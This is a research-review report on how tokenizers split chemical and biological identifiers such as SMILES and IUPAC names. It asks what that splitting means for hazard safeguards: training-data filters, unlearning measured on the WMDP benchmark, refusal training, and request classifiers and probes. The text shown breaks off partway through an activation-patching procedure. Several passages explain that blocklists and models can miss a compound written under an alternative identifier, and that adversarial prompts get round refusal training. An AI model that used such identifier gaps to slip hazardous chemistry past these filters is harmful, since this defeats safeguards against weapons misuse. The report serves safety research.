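# How the tokenization of chemical and biological names affects hazard filters and unlearning

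## Chemical names, tokens and the safeguards that read them

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually processes text as a series of tokens. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer first splits the text into these tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Most common English words become a single token, while chemical names, structure strings and biological sequences are mostly split into several.

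Developers try to keep some chemical and biological knowledge from users, especially knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for training data and durable removal of dangerous knowledge among its priorities in this area. Such safeguards have to recognize dangerous topics in text, and in chemistry that text may be a string that the tokenizer has split oddly. It is hard to establish whether the splitting weakens the safeguards, because chemical strings differ from ordinary words in several ways at once.

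### One compound, many strings

An identifier is any string that refers to a compound or a biological entity. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) compares the common identifiers, using aspirin as the example. Four of them matter most for this report.

| Identifier | Aspirin | What a chemist can recover from the string alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial name | aspirin | Nothing definite about the structure |
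| IUPAC name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid | The atoms and how they connect |
| Molecular formula | C₉H₈O₄ | How many atoms of each element |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` | The atoms and how they connect |

The IUPAC name follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. "Benzoic acid" stands for a six-carbon ring with an acid group on it, and "2-acetyloxy" for a second group at the neighbouring position. Systematic names quickly get longer as molecules get larger. *ChemInsight* (2026), a benchmark of chemical understanding, gives the example of quinine, whose IUPAC name is (R)-(6-methoxyquinolin-4-yl)((2S,4S,8R)-8-vinylquinuclidin-2-yl)methanol.

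SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as one line of text. Letters stand for atoms, "=" is a double bond, brackets hold side branches, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. Most hydrogen atoms are implied. In aspirin's string, the two carbons marked "1" are bonded even though most of the ring is written between them, so bonded atoms are not always adjacent in the text.

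None of this gives each compound a single, unique string. Caffeic acid has the same formula as aspirin. Reference works also list aspirin as acetylsalicylic acid and 2-acetoxybenzoic acid. `O=C(O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` is aspirin too, written from the other end with lower-case letters for the ring. Chemistry software can generate one "canonical" SMILES for a molecule, but different packages generate different ones, as Heidenreich (2026) points out in *Where to cut, how deep*. Another notation, InChI, does give each molecule a single string, but the strings are long and hard for people to read.

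Biologists also write molecules as strings of letters. They write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, with one letter for each amino acid, and DNA with the letters A, C, G and T. These strings can run to thousands of letters without a space.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most tokenizers learn their tokens from a sample of text. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method, for this purpose. BPE starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

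Suppose the sample holds only four words: "mint" nine times, "tint" three times, "mist" three times and "find" twice. The pair i+n occurs 14 times, more than any other, so it merges first. Then in+t leads with 12. After that merge, m+int leads with nine.

| Word | Count | Start | After i+n | After in+t | After m+int |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mint | 9 | m i n t | m in t | m int | mint |
| tint | 3 | t i n t | t in t | t int | t int |
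| mist | 3 | m i s t | m i s t | m i s t | m i s t |
| find | 2 | f i n d | f in d | f in d | f in d |

The common word has become one token, while the rarer "mist" is still in four pieces. A word that never appeared in the sample goes through the same merges in the same order: "stint" becomes s, t, int. (Sennrich and colleagues also mark the end of each word, which the example leaves out.)

The number of tokens in a name is a poor measure of how rare the name is, though rarer names tend to split into more tokens. "Tint" and "mist" occur equally often, but "tint" splits into two tokens and "mist" into four, because "tint" shares a run of letters with a common word. "Find" is rarer than "mist" and still splits into fewer tokens.

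*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced Unigram-LM, which works in the opposite direction from BPE. It starts with a large set of candidate pieces, estimates a probability for each, and repeatedly discards those that contribute least to its fit to the text. Because every piece has a probability, Unigram-LM can also produce and rank several ways of splitting the same string, whereas standard BPE produces only one.

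After the tokenizer splits the text, each token becomes a number, and the model looks up a learned list of values for that number. If the same string is split in two different ways, the model receives two different inputs. Most tokenizers also split text at spaces before any merging starts. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, note that "New York" can never be a single token under that rule, however common it is. The chemical name "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" also contains a space, so it can't be a single token either.

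### Where a safeguard can act

A developer can intervene at four points: in the training text, in the trained model's knowledge, in its willingness to answer, and in the traffic between model and user. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards at several stages so that one failure matters less. For tokenization, the important difference between these safeguards is the material each one works on.

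Data filtering happens before the model is trained. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence in a document triggers removal or closer review. A blocklist matches raw characters, so the model's tokenizer doesn't affect it. If it contains only the word "aspirin", it misses a document that identifies the drug only by its SMILES string. A learned text classifier is usually a small language model, so it does read tokens, but its tokenizer may split a name differently from the larger model's. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that looks up strings first and then runs a classifier on the documents that the lookups caught.

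Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The developer supplies a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. Both reach the model as tokens, but the training signal may act further in. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, present a method called CUT that works on internal activations, the values a model computes at each token on the way to its output. On forget text, CUT pushes the activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's grasp of the subject. On retain text, it penalises any drift from the original model. The quantity it minimises is

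$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where α sets how much weight the retained knowledge gets.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. No separate detector screens the requests, so the model must recognise them from its own tokens. The training leaves the model's knowledge in place. Li and colleagues called refusal training the primary safeguard at the time, and noted that adversarial prompts can get around it.

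Classifiers on requests and answers run while people use the model. They suit developers who keep the model on their own servers; someone who has downloaded a model can simply leave them out. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combine two types. External classifiers are separate language models that read the exchange as tokens. Linear probes read no text at all: they take activations that the guarded model has already computed and turn them into a score with a single set of learned weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which *x*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, *w* the learned weights and *n* the number of tokens:

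$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{T}x_j.$$

Because the average is over tokens, a string that splits into ten tokens contributes ten terms, while a one-token name contributes one. Tokenization therefore affects the score directly, but only measurement can show whether the effect is large enough to change a decision.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on these safeguards relies on one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release and notes that the unlearning method CUT is also called RMU.

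A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so WMDP tests proxy knowledge, meaning less sensitive facts that are precursors to, neighbours of or components of the hazardous ones. At least two experts checked every question, and the developers removed those that looked sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 removed biosecurity questions as a private set and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Accuracy on the private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones each time. This is decent support for the proxy in biology, but the check did not cover chemistry.

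CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the benchmark's biology questions. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The loss was larger in subjects closely related to the target, such as introductory virology.

Two features limit what WMDP can show about names and tokens. Li and colleagues scored a model by the letter it rated most probable among A, B, C and D, so the model never had to write out a compound's name. Each question also has one fixed wording, so a low score is evidence about that wording, and testing the same fact under another identifier would require another question. The original experiments applied unlearning only to biology and cybersecurity, because Li and colleagues doubted that removing chemical knowledge justified the damage to the model's general abilities.

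### Three explanations that are easily confused

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested language models on 896 approved drugs, identifying each by its trivial name, IUPAC name and SMILES in turn. One chemistry model with 14 billion parameters named a correct medical use for 38.8% of the drugs when given the trivial name and 2.1% when given the SMILES. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization, because replacing "aspirin" with its SMILES changes how the text splits into tokens, how often it appeared in training, and how much chemistry the model must do to interpret it.

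On the splitting account, a name in many pieces is harder to learn from, or to connect with facts, than a name in one piece. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting has an effect in ordinary text and separates it from the effect of frequency. BPE adds tokens in ranked order until the vocabulary reaches an arbitrary size the designer chooses, say 32,000. Candidates just above and just below that cutoff are about equally common, but those above it are single tokens and those below it are split in two. A jump in the model's predictions at the cutoff is therefore an effect of the split. In models of 850 million parameters, being a single token made a string about 2.7 times as probable. In models under 100 million parameters, the factor reached about 17. These models are small by current standards, and the study measured how well they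 predict the characters of a word, which is quite different from recalling a fact about a drug.

**Rarity.** The word "aspirin" appears in news, novels and medical advice, while the drug's SMILES string appears mostly in databases and papers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that recall also depends on whether the text gives an entity's proper name or refers to it by an alias or a pronoun. Rarity is also easy to measure badly. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities occur in a large training corpus and how often they occur in Wikidata, a public database that researchers have used as a stand-in for training text.

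**Chemical reasoning.** A reader who knows what aspirin does can still fail to recognise it in `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` without working out the structure. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. When asked to turn SMILES into IUPAC names for one set of molecules, the model managed about 33% at the low level and about 80% at the other two. The tokenizer was the same throughout, so the improvement came from more reasoning. In *ChemInsight*, reasoning models reached about 90% accuracy on SMILES questions and other models 76%, though the two groups also differed in many other ways. Tokenization could still affect performance in both studies, since a model might spend some of its extra reasoning on piecing together a string that was split awkwardly.

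The explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is how names are split, a better tokenizer should help. If the problem is rarity, a new tokenizer would do little, and the developer should check which identifiers appear in the training text and the forget set. If the problem is chemical reasoning, the gap should narrow as models improve, and a safeguard that happened to benefit from a model's poor grasp of SMILES would lose that benefit.

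### What a clean test holds fixed

A clean test of tokenization changes only how an identifier is split into tokens. It keeps the compound, the question, the identifier's exact characters and the number of times it occurs in the training text the same. Saadi and Wang held the compound and the question fixed, which suited their purpose, but each change of identifier changed the characters, the tokenization and the frequency in the training text together.

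Lesci and colleagues explain that giving a trained model the same string split into tokens in two different ways does not isolate the effect of the split. The model was trained on only one of those splits, so the comparison also includes the effect of unfamiliar input. It is better to train separate models. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, each using a different existing tokenizer. All 14 had trouble with technical notation in science and mathematics, which suggests that no popular tokenizer avoids the problem. However, these tokenizers differ in many ways, including vocabulary size and the treatment of digits. To isolate the effects of individual choices, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of tokenizers, with a single difference within each pair.

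A tokenizer that packs more text into each token gives a model more text for the same number of tokens, so a comparison of tokenizers can't hold both amounts fixed. In the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes of text with one tokenizer and 471 with another. They fixed the number of tokens, because fixing the text would have given some models more training steps than others, and then trained four models on equal text as a check. This choice could matter a good deal for a rare chemical name, because more text may mean more occurrences of the name.

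The choice of score also matters when comparing tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that bits per byte, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, gives some tokenizers better scores even when the models have learned nothing. They prove that no such measure can have all the properties one would want for comparing tokenizers. In their test of untrained models, bits per byte varied widely with vocabulary size, while accuracy on lettered options stayed exactly constant. A multiple-choice test in the style of WMDP is therefore reasonable for such comparisons, provided that its questions identify each compound in more than one way.

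To test a safeguard, a researcher would have to add it to each model in such a family in the same way, for example by using the same forget set for each model or the same labelled examples for each classifier. Heidenreich compared BPE and Unigram-LM on SMILES with all else equal and found that they produce largely different vocabularies, but trained no language models. Lesci and colleagues and Altıntaş and colleagues trained models on general text, but measured prediction and question answering with no safeguard.

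## How tokenizers split chemical notation

Chatbots read chemical strings with a tokenizer trained mostly on ordinary text. Researchers who train models on molecules alone often use a tokenizer built for chemistry, and much of the work on splitting chemical notation concerns these specialised tokenizers. The studies below measured how compactly a tokenizer encodes a molecule, whether it can represent every atom, or how well a model then does chemistry. They show what a model, or a classifier built from one, receives as input from a chemical string, but none of them tested a data filter, an unlearning method or a classifier on requests.

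In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) ran 1,000 molecules through the tokenizer of Qwen3, a general-purpose model. The median SMILES string was 28 tokens long. IUPAC names averaged 47, so a molecule's systematic name usually takes more tokens than its SMILES string, even though the name contains recognisable parts of words. SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string decodes to a valid molecule, had a median of 101. Despite taking more tokens than SMILES, IUPAC names were the best or joint-best notation for matching a molecule to a written description in all 16 models tested.

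Only one incident in that study resembled a safeguard at work. A chemistry model called ether0 misidentified pneumocandin, an antifungal drug, as a chemical weapon and refused to continue. Raja and colleagues classed this as a hallucination, and a single case can't show whether the splitting of the string contributed to the error.

### Characters, atoms and learned pieces

*Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* (2026) sorts SMILES tokenizers into character-level, atom-level and motif-level designs, where a motif is a piece of a molecule larger than one atom. A character-level tokenizer makes every character a token. Its vocabulary is tiny, but it splits "Br" (bromine) into "B" (boron) and a meaningless "r".

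An atom-level tokenizer uses a fixed pattern to keep each atom's symbol whole, along with anything inside square brackets. SMILES uses the brackets for atoms that need extra detail, such as a charge, and for elements outside a short list of common ones. The PyPI page for *SMILES Pair Encoding (SmilesPE)*, a chemical tokenizer, shows an atom-level split of `CC[N+](C)(C)Cc1ccccc1Br`, a small molecule with a charged nitrogen. The table compares that split with a character-level one and with Smirk, a design described below.

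| Design | `[N+]` becomes | `Br` becomes | Tokens in the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level | `[` `N` `+` `]` | `B` `r` | 23 |
| Atom-level | `[N+]` | `Br` | 19 |
| Smirk | `[` `N` `+` `]` | `Br` | 22 |

Aspirin's SMILES has no brackets or two-letter symbols, so all three designs split it into the same 24 tokens. In an example from the documentation of DeepChem, an open-source library for machine learning in chemistry, an atom-level tokenizer converts each carbon in aspirin to 16 and each oxygen to 19. The model therefore starts with the same value for a carbon in the ring and the carbon in the acid group, and must infer the difference from the surrounding tokens. Models do the same for ordinary words with several senses, but almost every token in a SMILES string is ambiguous in this way.

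*SMILES Pair Encoding* (2021) applied BPE to this problem. The method (SPE) starts from atom-level tokens, learns the most frequent substrings in a large chemical dataset, and adds them to the vocabulary, so a common fragment can be a single token. According to Heidenreich, SPE and the closely related Atom Pair Encoding (APE) learn roughly 3,000 to 5,300 tokens.

Atom-in-SMILES keeps one token per atom but includes the atom's surroundings in the token. Ucak, Ashyrmamatov and Lee (2023), in *Improving the quality of chemical language model outcomes with atom-in-SMILES tokenization*, illustrate it with the amino acid glycine, whose SMILES is `NCC(=O)O`. An atom-level tokenizer gives glycine's two carbons the same token, while Atom-in-SMILES gives them different ones. One token represents a non-ring carbon with two hydrogens, next to a carbon and a nitrogen, and the other represents a non-ring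 carbon with no hydrogens, next to a carbon and two oxygens. The original SMILES can always be recovered from these tokens.

To test the design, Ucak and colleagues trained models to convert scrambled SMILES strings into canonical ones, using training data full of near-identical molecules. On one restricted set of test molecules, models using Atom-in-SMILES tokens got 59.9% exactly right, compared with 50.9% for models using atom-level tokens. On the least restricted set, they got 37.3% and 34.2%. Atom-in-SMILES tokens include information only about an atom's immediate neighbours, so two atoms in similar surroundings still share a token. The vocabulary also has no natural upper limit, because new surroundings need new tokens.

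ExACT, a similar but more recent design, attaches bond, branch and ring marks to the atom they belong to, so aspirin yields tokens such as `(=[O])`, a double-bonded oxygen on a side branch. Begušić, Pintar and colleagues (2026) tested it on predicting how well compounds dissolve in water in *Explicitness in SMILES representation via ExACT*, and found that spelling out more detail improved the predictions. However, the predictors were decision-tree models that used how often each token occurred and ignored token order, so the gain may not carry over to a language model.

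Smirk, by contrast, splits a string into atoms and then splits each bracketed atom into its parts. Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan (2024) designed it in *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models*. Its vocabulary has 165 tokens, made up of 158 chemical symbols and seven special markers. These tokens can encode any string that follows OpenSMILES, the open specification of the notation.

Smirk needs two steps because the same letters can mean different things inside and outside brackets. `Sc` is a sulfur atom bonded to a ring carbon, while `[Sc]` is the metal scandium. ChemBERTa, an earlier chemistry model, uses one token for both. Wadell and colleagues counted more than half a million occurrences of this clash in PubChem, a public database of compounds, but note that its practical effect is unclear, since ChemBERTa and general language models perform well despite it. Smirk's drawback is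 that it produces longer sequences, because each bracketed atom takes at least two more tokens than it would at the atom level.

### Coverage and unknown tokens

A tokenizer has full coverage if it can represent every valid string without losing information. Atom-level tokenizers fall short because they need a separate token for each form of bracketed atom they recognise. A bracketed atom can specify an element, isotope, spatial arrangement, charge and number of hydrogens all at once. With 118 elements and charges from −15 to +15, element and charge alone give 3,658 combinations. The other details bring the total to more than 28 trillion, although chemists will never encounter most of these forms.

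If a form is not on such a tokenizer's list, the tokenizer replaces it with a single "unknown" marker. Every unlisted atom gets the same marker, so the model can't distinguish one unlisted element from another, or a charged atom from a neutral one. For example, the chemotherapy drug cisplatin has an isomer that is not an effective drug, though it has the same atoms and bonds in a different spatial arrangement. SMILES records the difference inside a bracket, so if the tokenizer discards the bracket, the model can't distinguish the two compounds.

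SPE and APE have the same problem because they build longer tokens from atom-level ones. The unknown marker made up 18.9% of the tokens they produced on MoleculeNet, a standard collection of chemistry tests, and about half on tmQM, a dataset of metal compounds.

Context might let a model guess what the marker hides. To measure how much is truly lost, Wadell and colleagues built a simple statistical model that predicts each character from the four characters on either side. They then made a second version that can't distinguish between the characters a given tokenizer would hide. The information lost is the gap between the two sets of predictions,

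$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B\,\|\,B') = \sum B\,(\log B - \log B'),$$

where *B* is the probability from the full model and *B*′ the probability from the restricted one. The tokenizer of MoLFormer, a chemistry model from IBM, lost 0.1 nats per molecule on MoleculeNet and 40.3 on tmQM. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so 40.3 nats is as much information as the answers to 58 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions.

General-purpose tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma, do not produce unknown tokens, because they can split anything unfamiliar into smaller pieces. A chatbot or a request classifier built on a general language model therefore receives every character of a chemical string, however awkwardly the string is split. Unknown tokens would be a concern for a safeguard built on a chemistry model with a closed vocabulary, because the tokenizer could turn two different compounds into the same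 sequence of tokens.

Wadell and colleagues also tested whether coverage affects results on later tasks. They trained 18 small models from scratch, with 11 tokenizers and three ways of writing molecules, on about 245 million molecules each, then trained each model further on 13 prediction tasks from MoleculeNet and tmQM. SPE and APE gave worse results than atom-level tokens, both in the initial training and on the later tasks. Smirk, which has full coverage, improved results on the metal compounds of tmQM, where the other tokenizers had been losing information. It made little difference on MoleculeNet, whose molecules rarely contain unusual atoms.

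This is a fairly clean comparison of whole tokenizers, since the models shared an architecture and training data. It is a less clean test of coverage, because the tokenizers also differed in vocabulary size and token length. The models had about 25 million parameters, not counting embedding tables, and predicted chemical properties. The experiment did not test whether they could recognise compounds that a safeguard should catch.

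### BPE and Unigram-LM on the same base

Tokenizers with full coverage can still differ in which longer pieces they add. Heidenreich compared BPE and Unigram-LM, starting both from Smirk's 165 tokens so that neither could gain an advantage from coverage. There was reason to expect that the two methods might find the same pieces, since both look for frequent ones, the alphabet is small, and the rules of chemistry allow only certain sequences.

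The comparison covers 22 matched conditions, each with one tokenizer of each kind trained on the same molecules. Eighteen conditions use molecules from PubChem, from a database of drug-like compounds, or from a database of natural products. For each of these sources, Heidenreich tested vocabulary sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, once allowing learned pieces to cross the edge of a bracketed atom and once forbidding it. Two more conditions use PubChem with 2,048 tokens, and the last two use a supplier's very large catalogue of made-to-order compounds.

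The measure of vocabulary overlap is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of pieces that both tokenizers learned by the number that at least one of them learned:

$$J = \frac{|V_{\text{BPE}} \cap V_{\text{UL}}|}{|V_{\text{BPE}} \cup V_{\text{UL}}|}.$$

Here each *V* is the set of learned pieces longer than one symbol, excluding the shared base. *J* is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In one PubChem condition with 256 tokens, BPE and Unigram-LM shared 10 pieces, while 89 belonged only to BPE and 87 only to Unigram-LM, so *J* = 10/186 ≈ 0.054.

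The overlap between the two methods' vocabularies ranged from 0.010 to 0.161 across all 22 conditions. Training the same algorithm twice on the same data gave an overlap of exactly 1, so chance variation can't explain the low values. The shared pieces were mostly plain carbon chains and other unremarkable fragments. When Heidenreich weighted each piece by how often it appeared in new molecules, the overlap never rose above 0.05, so the two methods differed most in the pieces a model would encounter most often. A further pair of vocabularies with 8,192 tokens overlapped no more than the smaller ones did, although many of the pieces at that size were too rare for a model to learn well.

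The other main measure is the average number of tokens per molecule, known as fertility and written *f*. The relative gap between the two tokenizers is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|f_{\text{BPE}} - f_{\text{UL}}|}{\tfrac{1}{2}(f_{\text{BPE}} + f_{\text{UL}})}.$$

Unigram-LM used more tokens than BPE in every condition, by about 34% to 52%. Heidenreich summarises the gap as 29–41% more tokens, but the formula behind those figures divides the difference by the average of the two counts instead of by BPE's count. In one PubChem condition, the average molecule took 36.1 tokens under BPE and 50.9 under Unigram-LM, which is 41% more, but the formula gives 34%.

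Nicotine can be written as `CN1CCCC1c1cccnc1` and serotonin as `NCCc1c[nH]c2ccc(O)cc12`, leaving out spatial detail. With vocabularies of 1,024 tokens, BPE splits these strings into a few large pieces that span whole rings and chains. Unigram-LM leaves most atoms in tokens of their own or in very small pieces, so it needs five more tokens than BPE for nicotine and seven more for serotonin.

The same pattern appears in functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. BPE kept a double-bonded oxygen and its bond (`=O`) in one token at least 95% of the time, while Unigram-LM did so at most 3% of the time.

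Yet the two methods rarely cut a molecule in incompatible places. For 80% to 99% of molecules, depending on the condition, BPE's split was Unigram-LM's split with some of the cuts removed. For instance, if Unigram-LM splits a string as ab·c·d·ef, BPE might split it as abc·def, but would seldom cut between a and b. Conflicts of that kind affected fewer than 0.7% of possible positions in every condition.

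Heidenreich also rewrote molecules as different but equally valid SMILES strings. Rewriting changed 24% to 38% of the tokens under BPE and 11% to 22% under Unigram-LM. Finer pieces, such as Unigram-LM's, are thus more stable, as one would expect, because rewriting changes only the order of the atoms.

These results describe how a safeguard's input is split into tokens, but not how the split affects the safeguard. The vocabularies are also far smaller than a chatbot's and come only from SMILES strings. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and has to cover many languages and computer code as well. The gap between BPE and Unigram-LM may reverse outside chemistry, since an earlier comparison on proteins found that Unigram-LM used fewer tokens than BPE.

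### Splitting the same unit the same way

A tokenizer could be compact and lose nothing, and still split the same chemical unit differently from one molecule to the next. Nam, Sun and Jung (2026), in *Molecular Strings for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They define a unit as the smallest part of a string under the notation's own rules, such as an atom symbol in SMILES. For each occurrence of a unit they record its tokenization pattern: which tokens contain it, in what order, and where it sits within them. Tokenization consistency is then

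$$TC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \max_p n(u,p),$$

where *n*(*u*, *p*) is the number of times unit *u* occurs with pattern *p*, and *N* is the count of all units in the sample. The sum adds up the occurrences that follow each unit's most common pattern. A score of 1 means that every unit is always split in the same way.

Suppose a tokenizer turns ethanol, `CCO`, into one token and ethane, `CC`, into two. The unit C then occurs four times, once at the start of the ethanol token, once in the middle of it, and twice alone. Its most common pattern, appearing alone, accounts for two of the four. The unit O occurs once, with one pattern, so the score is (2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. An atom-level tokenizer would score 1 on both molecules, because each atom would always be its own token. A tokenizer can therefore score perfectly while giving every carbon the same token, which is the weakness that Atom-in-SMILES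 was meant to fix.

Nam and colleagues took 10,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive compounds, with 1,000 from each of ten molecular-weight ranges. They compared SMILES, SELFIES, IUPAC names and their own notation, LAUGHS, which describes a molecule as a series of named groups. SMILES scored lowest and LAUGHS highest under all three tokenizers they tried. They attribute this to how the notations mark boundaries. LAUGHS separates its units with spaces and SELFIES puts each symbol in brackets, while SMILES runs its symbols together, so a tokenizer can merge neighbouring atoms in many different ways.

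The ranking needs some care because the units differ between notations. In an IUPAC name, a whole run of letters such as "acetyloxybenzoic" is one unit, and if it occurs only once in the sample, the formula automatically counts it as perfectly consistent. The unit C in SMILES occurs many thousands of times in many different contexts, so its score isn't raised this way. The comparison between SMILES and SELFIES is more informative because both write molecules atom by atom, and it supports the explanation based on boundaries.

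A notation can split consistently and still give poor results. Nam and colleagues trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model to edit molecules on instruction, each using a different notation. The LAUGHS copy produced exactly the right molecule 64.8% of the time and the SMILES copy 48.4%, but the SELFIES copy reached only 21.0%, even though SELFIES splits very consistently. A variant of SMILES that keeps the atoms of the original and edited molecules in matching order reached 60.8%. It uses the same symbols as ordinary SMILES, so changing only the order of the atoms closed most of the gap between SMILES and LAUGHS.

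## What a model knows about a compound under its different names

A tokenizer determines what a model receives from a chemical string. A safeguard also depends on what the model can recall about the compound, because a filter must connect the string with a hazard before it can act. Saadi and Wang's benchmark, ChemIDBench, measures this recall directly by asking models the same questions about the same drugs under three identifiers. The choice of identifier largely determined which questions the models could answer.

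### The same questions under three identifiers

Saadi and Wang started with 3,025 molecules that ChEMBL lists as having approved medical uses. They removed salts, mixtures, duplicates and molecules of extreme size, then drugs whose recorded uses were too general to score. Each of the 896 remaining drugs has a trivial name, an IUPAC name and a SMILES string.

There are seven questions about each drug. Two cover its common name and the condition it treats. The other five cover structural facts that software can compute: the molecular formula, whether there is a benzene ring (the six-carbon ring found in aspirin), and the numbers of nitrogen atoms, rings and non-hydrogen atoms.

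The seven models have between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Two of them, both called ChemDFM, had extra training in chemistry. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to two of the questions.

| Model | Use, from trivial name | Use, from IUPAC name | Use, from SMILES | Benzene ring, from trivial name | Benzene ring, from SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 76.7 | 94.6 |
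| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 22.5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 70.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.8 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 58.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 57.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 71.0 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.6 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 67.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 65.5 | 90.4 |

The models named a correct use for 22.5% to 43.5% of the drugs when given the trivial name, but for only 0.9% to 3.7% when given the SMILES string. When asked about the benzene ring, they scored 13 to 28 percentage points higher with SMILES than with the trivial name. SMILES therefore works well for facts that are visible in the structure but poorly for facts that people attach to a drug's name.

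The pattern also holds for individual drugs. ChemDFM-v2.0 gave the right use from the name but not from SMILES for 333 drugs, and the reverse for only four. On the other structural questions, the models also counted nitrogen atoms more accurately from structural strings, but five of the seven gave the molecular formula most accurately from the trivial name, presumably because they had memorised it.

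The scores for medical use probably understate what the models know, because Saadi and Wang discarded any condition shared by more than 2% of the candidate drugs and rejected answers longer than 12 words. The scores may also overstate it, because many drug names hint at the drug's use. Names ending in "-triptan" belong to migraine drugs and names ending in "-caine" mostly to local anaesthetics, so a model can sometimes guess the use without knowing anything about the particular drug. SMILES strings also contain clues, but using them requires knowledge of chemistry.

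### Recognising a drug without recalling its use

The models may not recognise the drug from its SMILES string, which would explain the gap. Saadi and Wang checked this in two ways.

The easier check gave the model a SMILES string and two trivial names, one correct and one wrong. To pass, the model had to choose the correct name three times, each time against a separately drawn wrong name. ChemDFM-v2.0 passed for 576 drugs. It gave a correct use for 42.7% of these from the name but only 4.0% from SMILES, hardly better than the 2.8% it scored on drugs for which it failed the check. The check is lenient, since random guessing would pass for about one drug in eight, or 112 drugs. Qwen2.5-7B passed for 240, so many of its passes may have been luck.

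In the stricter check, the model had to write the trivial name without options to choose from, and ChemDFM-v2.0 did this correctly for 62 drugs. It gave a correct use for 25 of them (40.3%) from the name, but for only two (3.2%) from SMILES. Saadi and Wang call this a cross-identifier binding failure, meaning that the model fails to retrieve a fact through one identifier that it retrieves through another for the same molecule.

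The stricter check provides little evidence outside the chemistry models, because the general-purpose models each named only one to seven drugs correctly. ChemDFM-v1.5 named 72 correctly, and the gap between its scores was much smaller, with 19.4% from the name and 8.3% from SMILES.

There is better evidence that the models contain the facts. When Saadi and Wang added the trivial name to the prompt beside the SMILES string, ChemDFM-v2.0's score for medical use rose from 2.1% to 36.3%, close to the 38.6% it reached from the name alone. Across six models, adding the name closed 92% to 99% of the gap between the SMILES-only and name-only scores. A test that used only SMILES would therefore badly underestimate these models' knowledge.

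This doesn't show that the name helped the models interpret the string, because they could have answered from the name alone. Another experiment suggests that they did so for questions about medical use. When the string and the name belonged to different drugs, answers about medical use mostly matched the named drug, while answers about benzene rings matched the drug the string described.

The models could rarely supply the missing name themselves. Saadi and Wang had six of them name the compound from its SMILES string, then answer a question with that name in the prompt. The models named 0.1% to 12.0% of the compounds correctly, and ChemDFM-v2.0 then gave a correct use for 4.9%. The same experiment covered four kinds of fact about each drug, and using a name from a database closed most of the gap.

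### Activation patching

Saadi and Wang also looked for the failure inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations at every token. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Here is the procedure, using aspirin as an example.

1. The model reads an unfinished sentence about what "the molecule commonly known as aspirin" treats. The researchers save the activations at the last token of the prompt, after one chosen layer.
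2. The model reads the same sentence with aspirin's SMILES string in place of the name. The researchers record how probable the model considers the correct ending.
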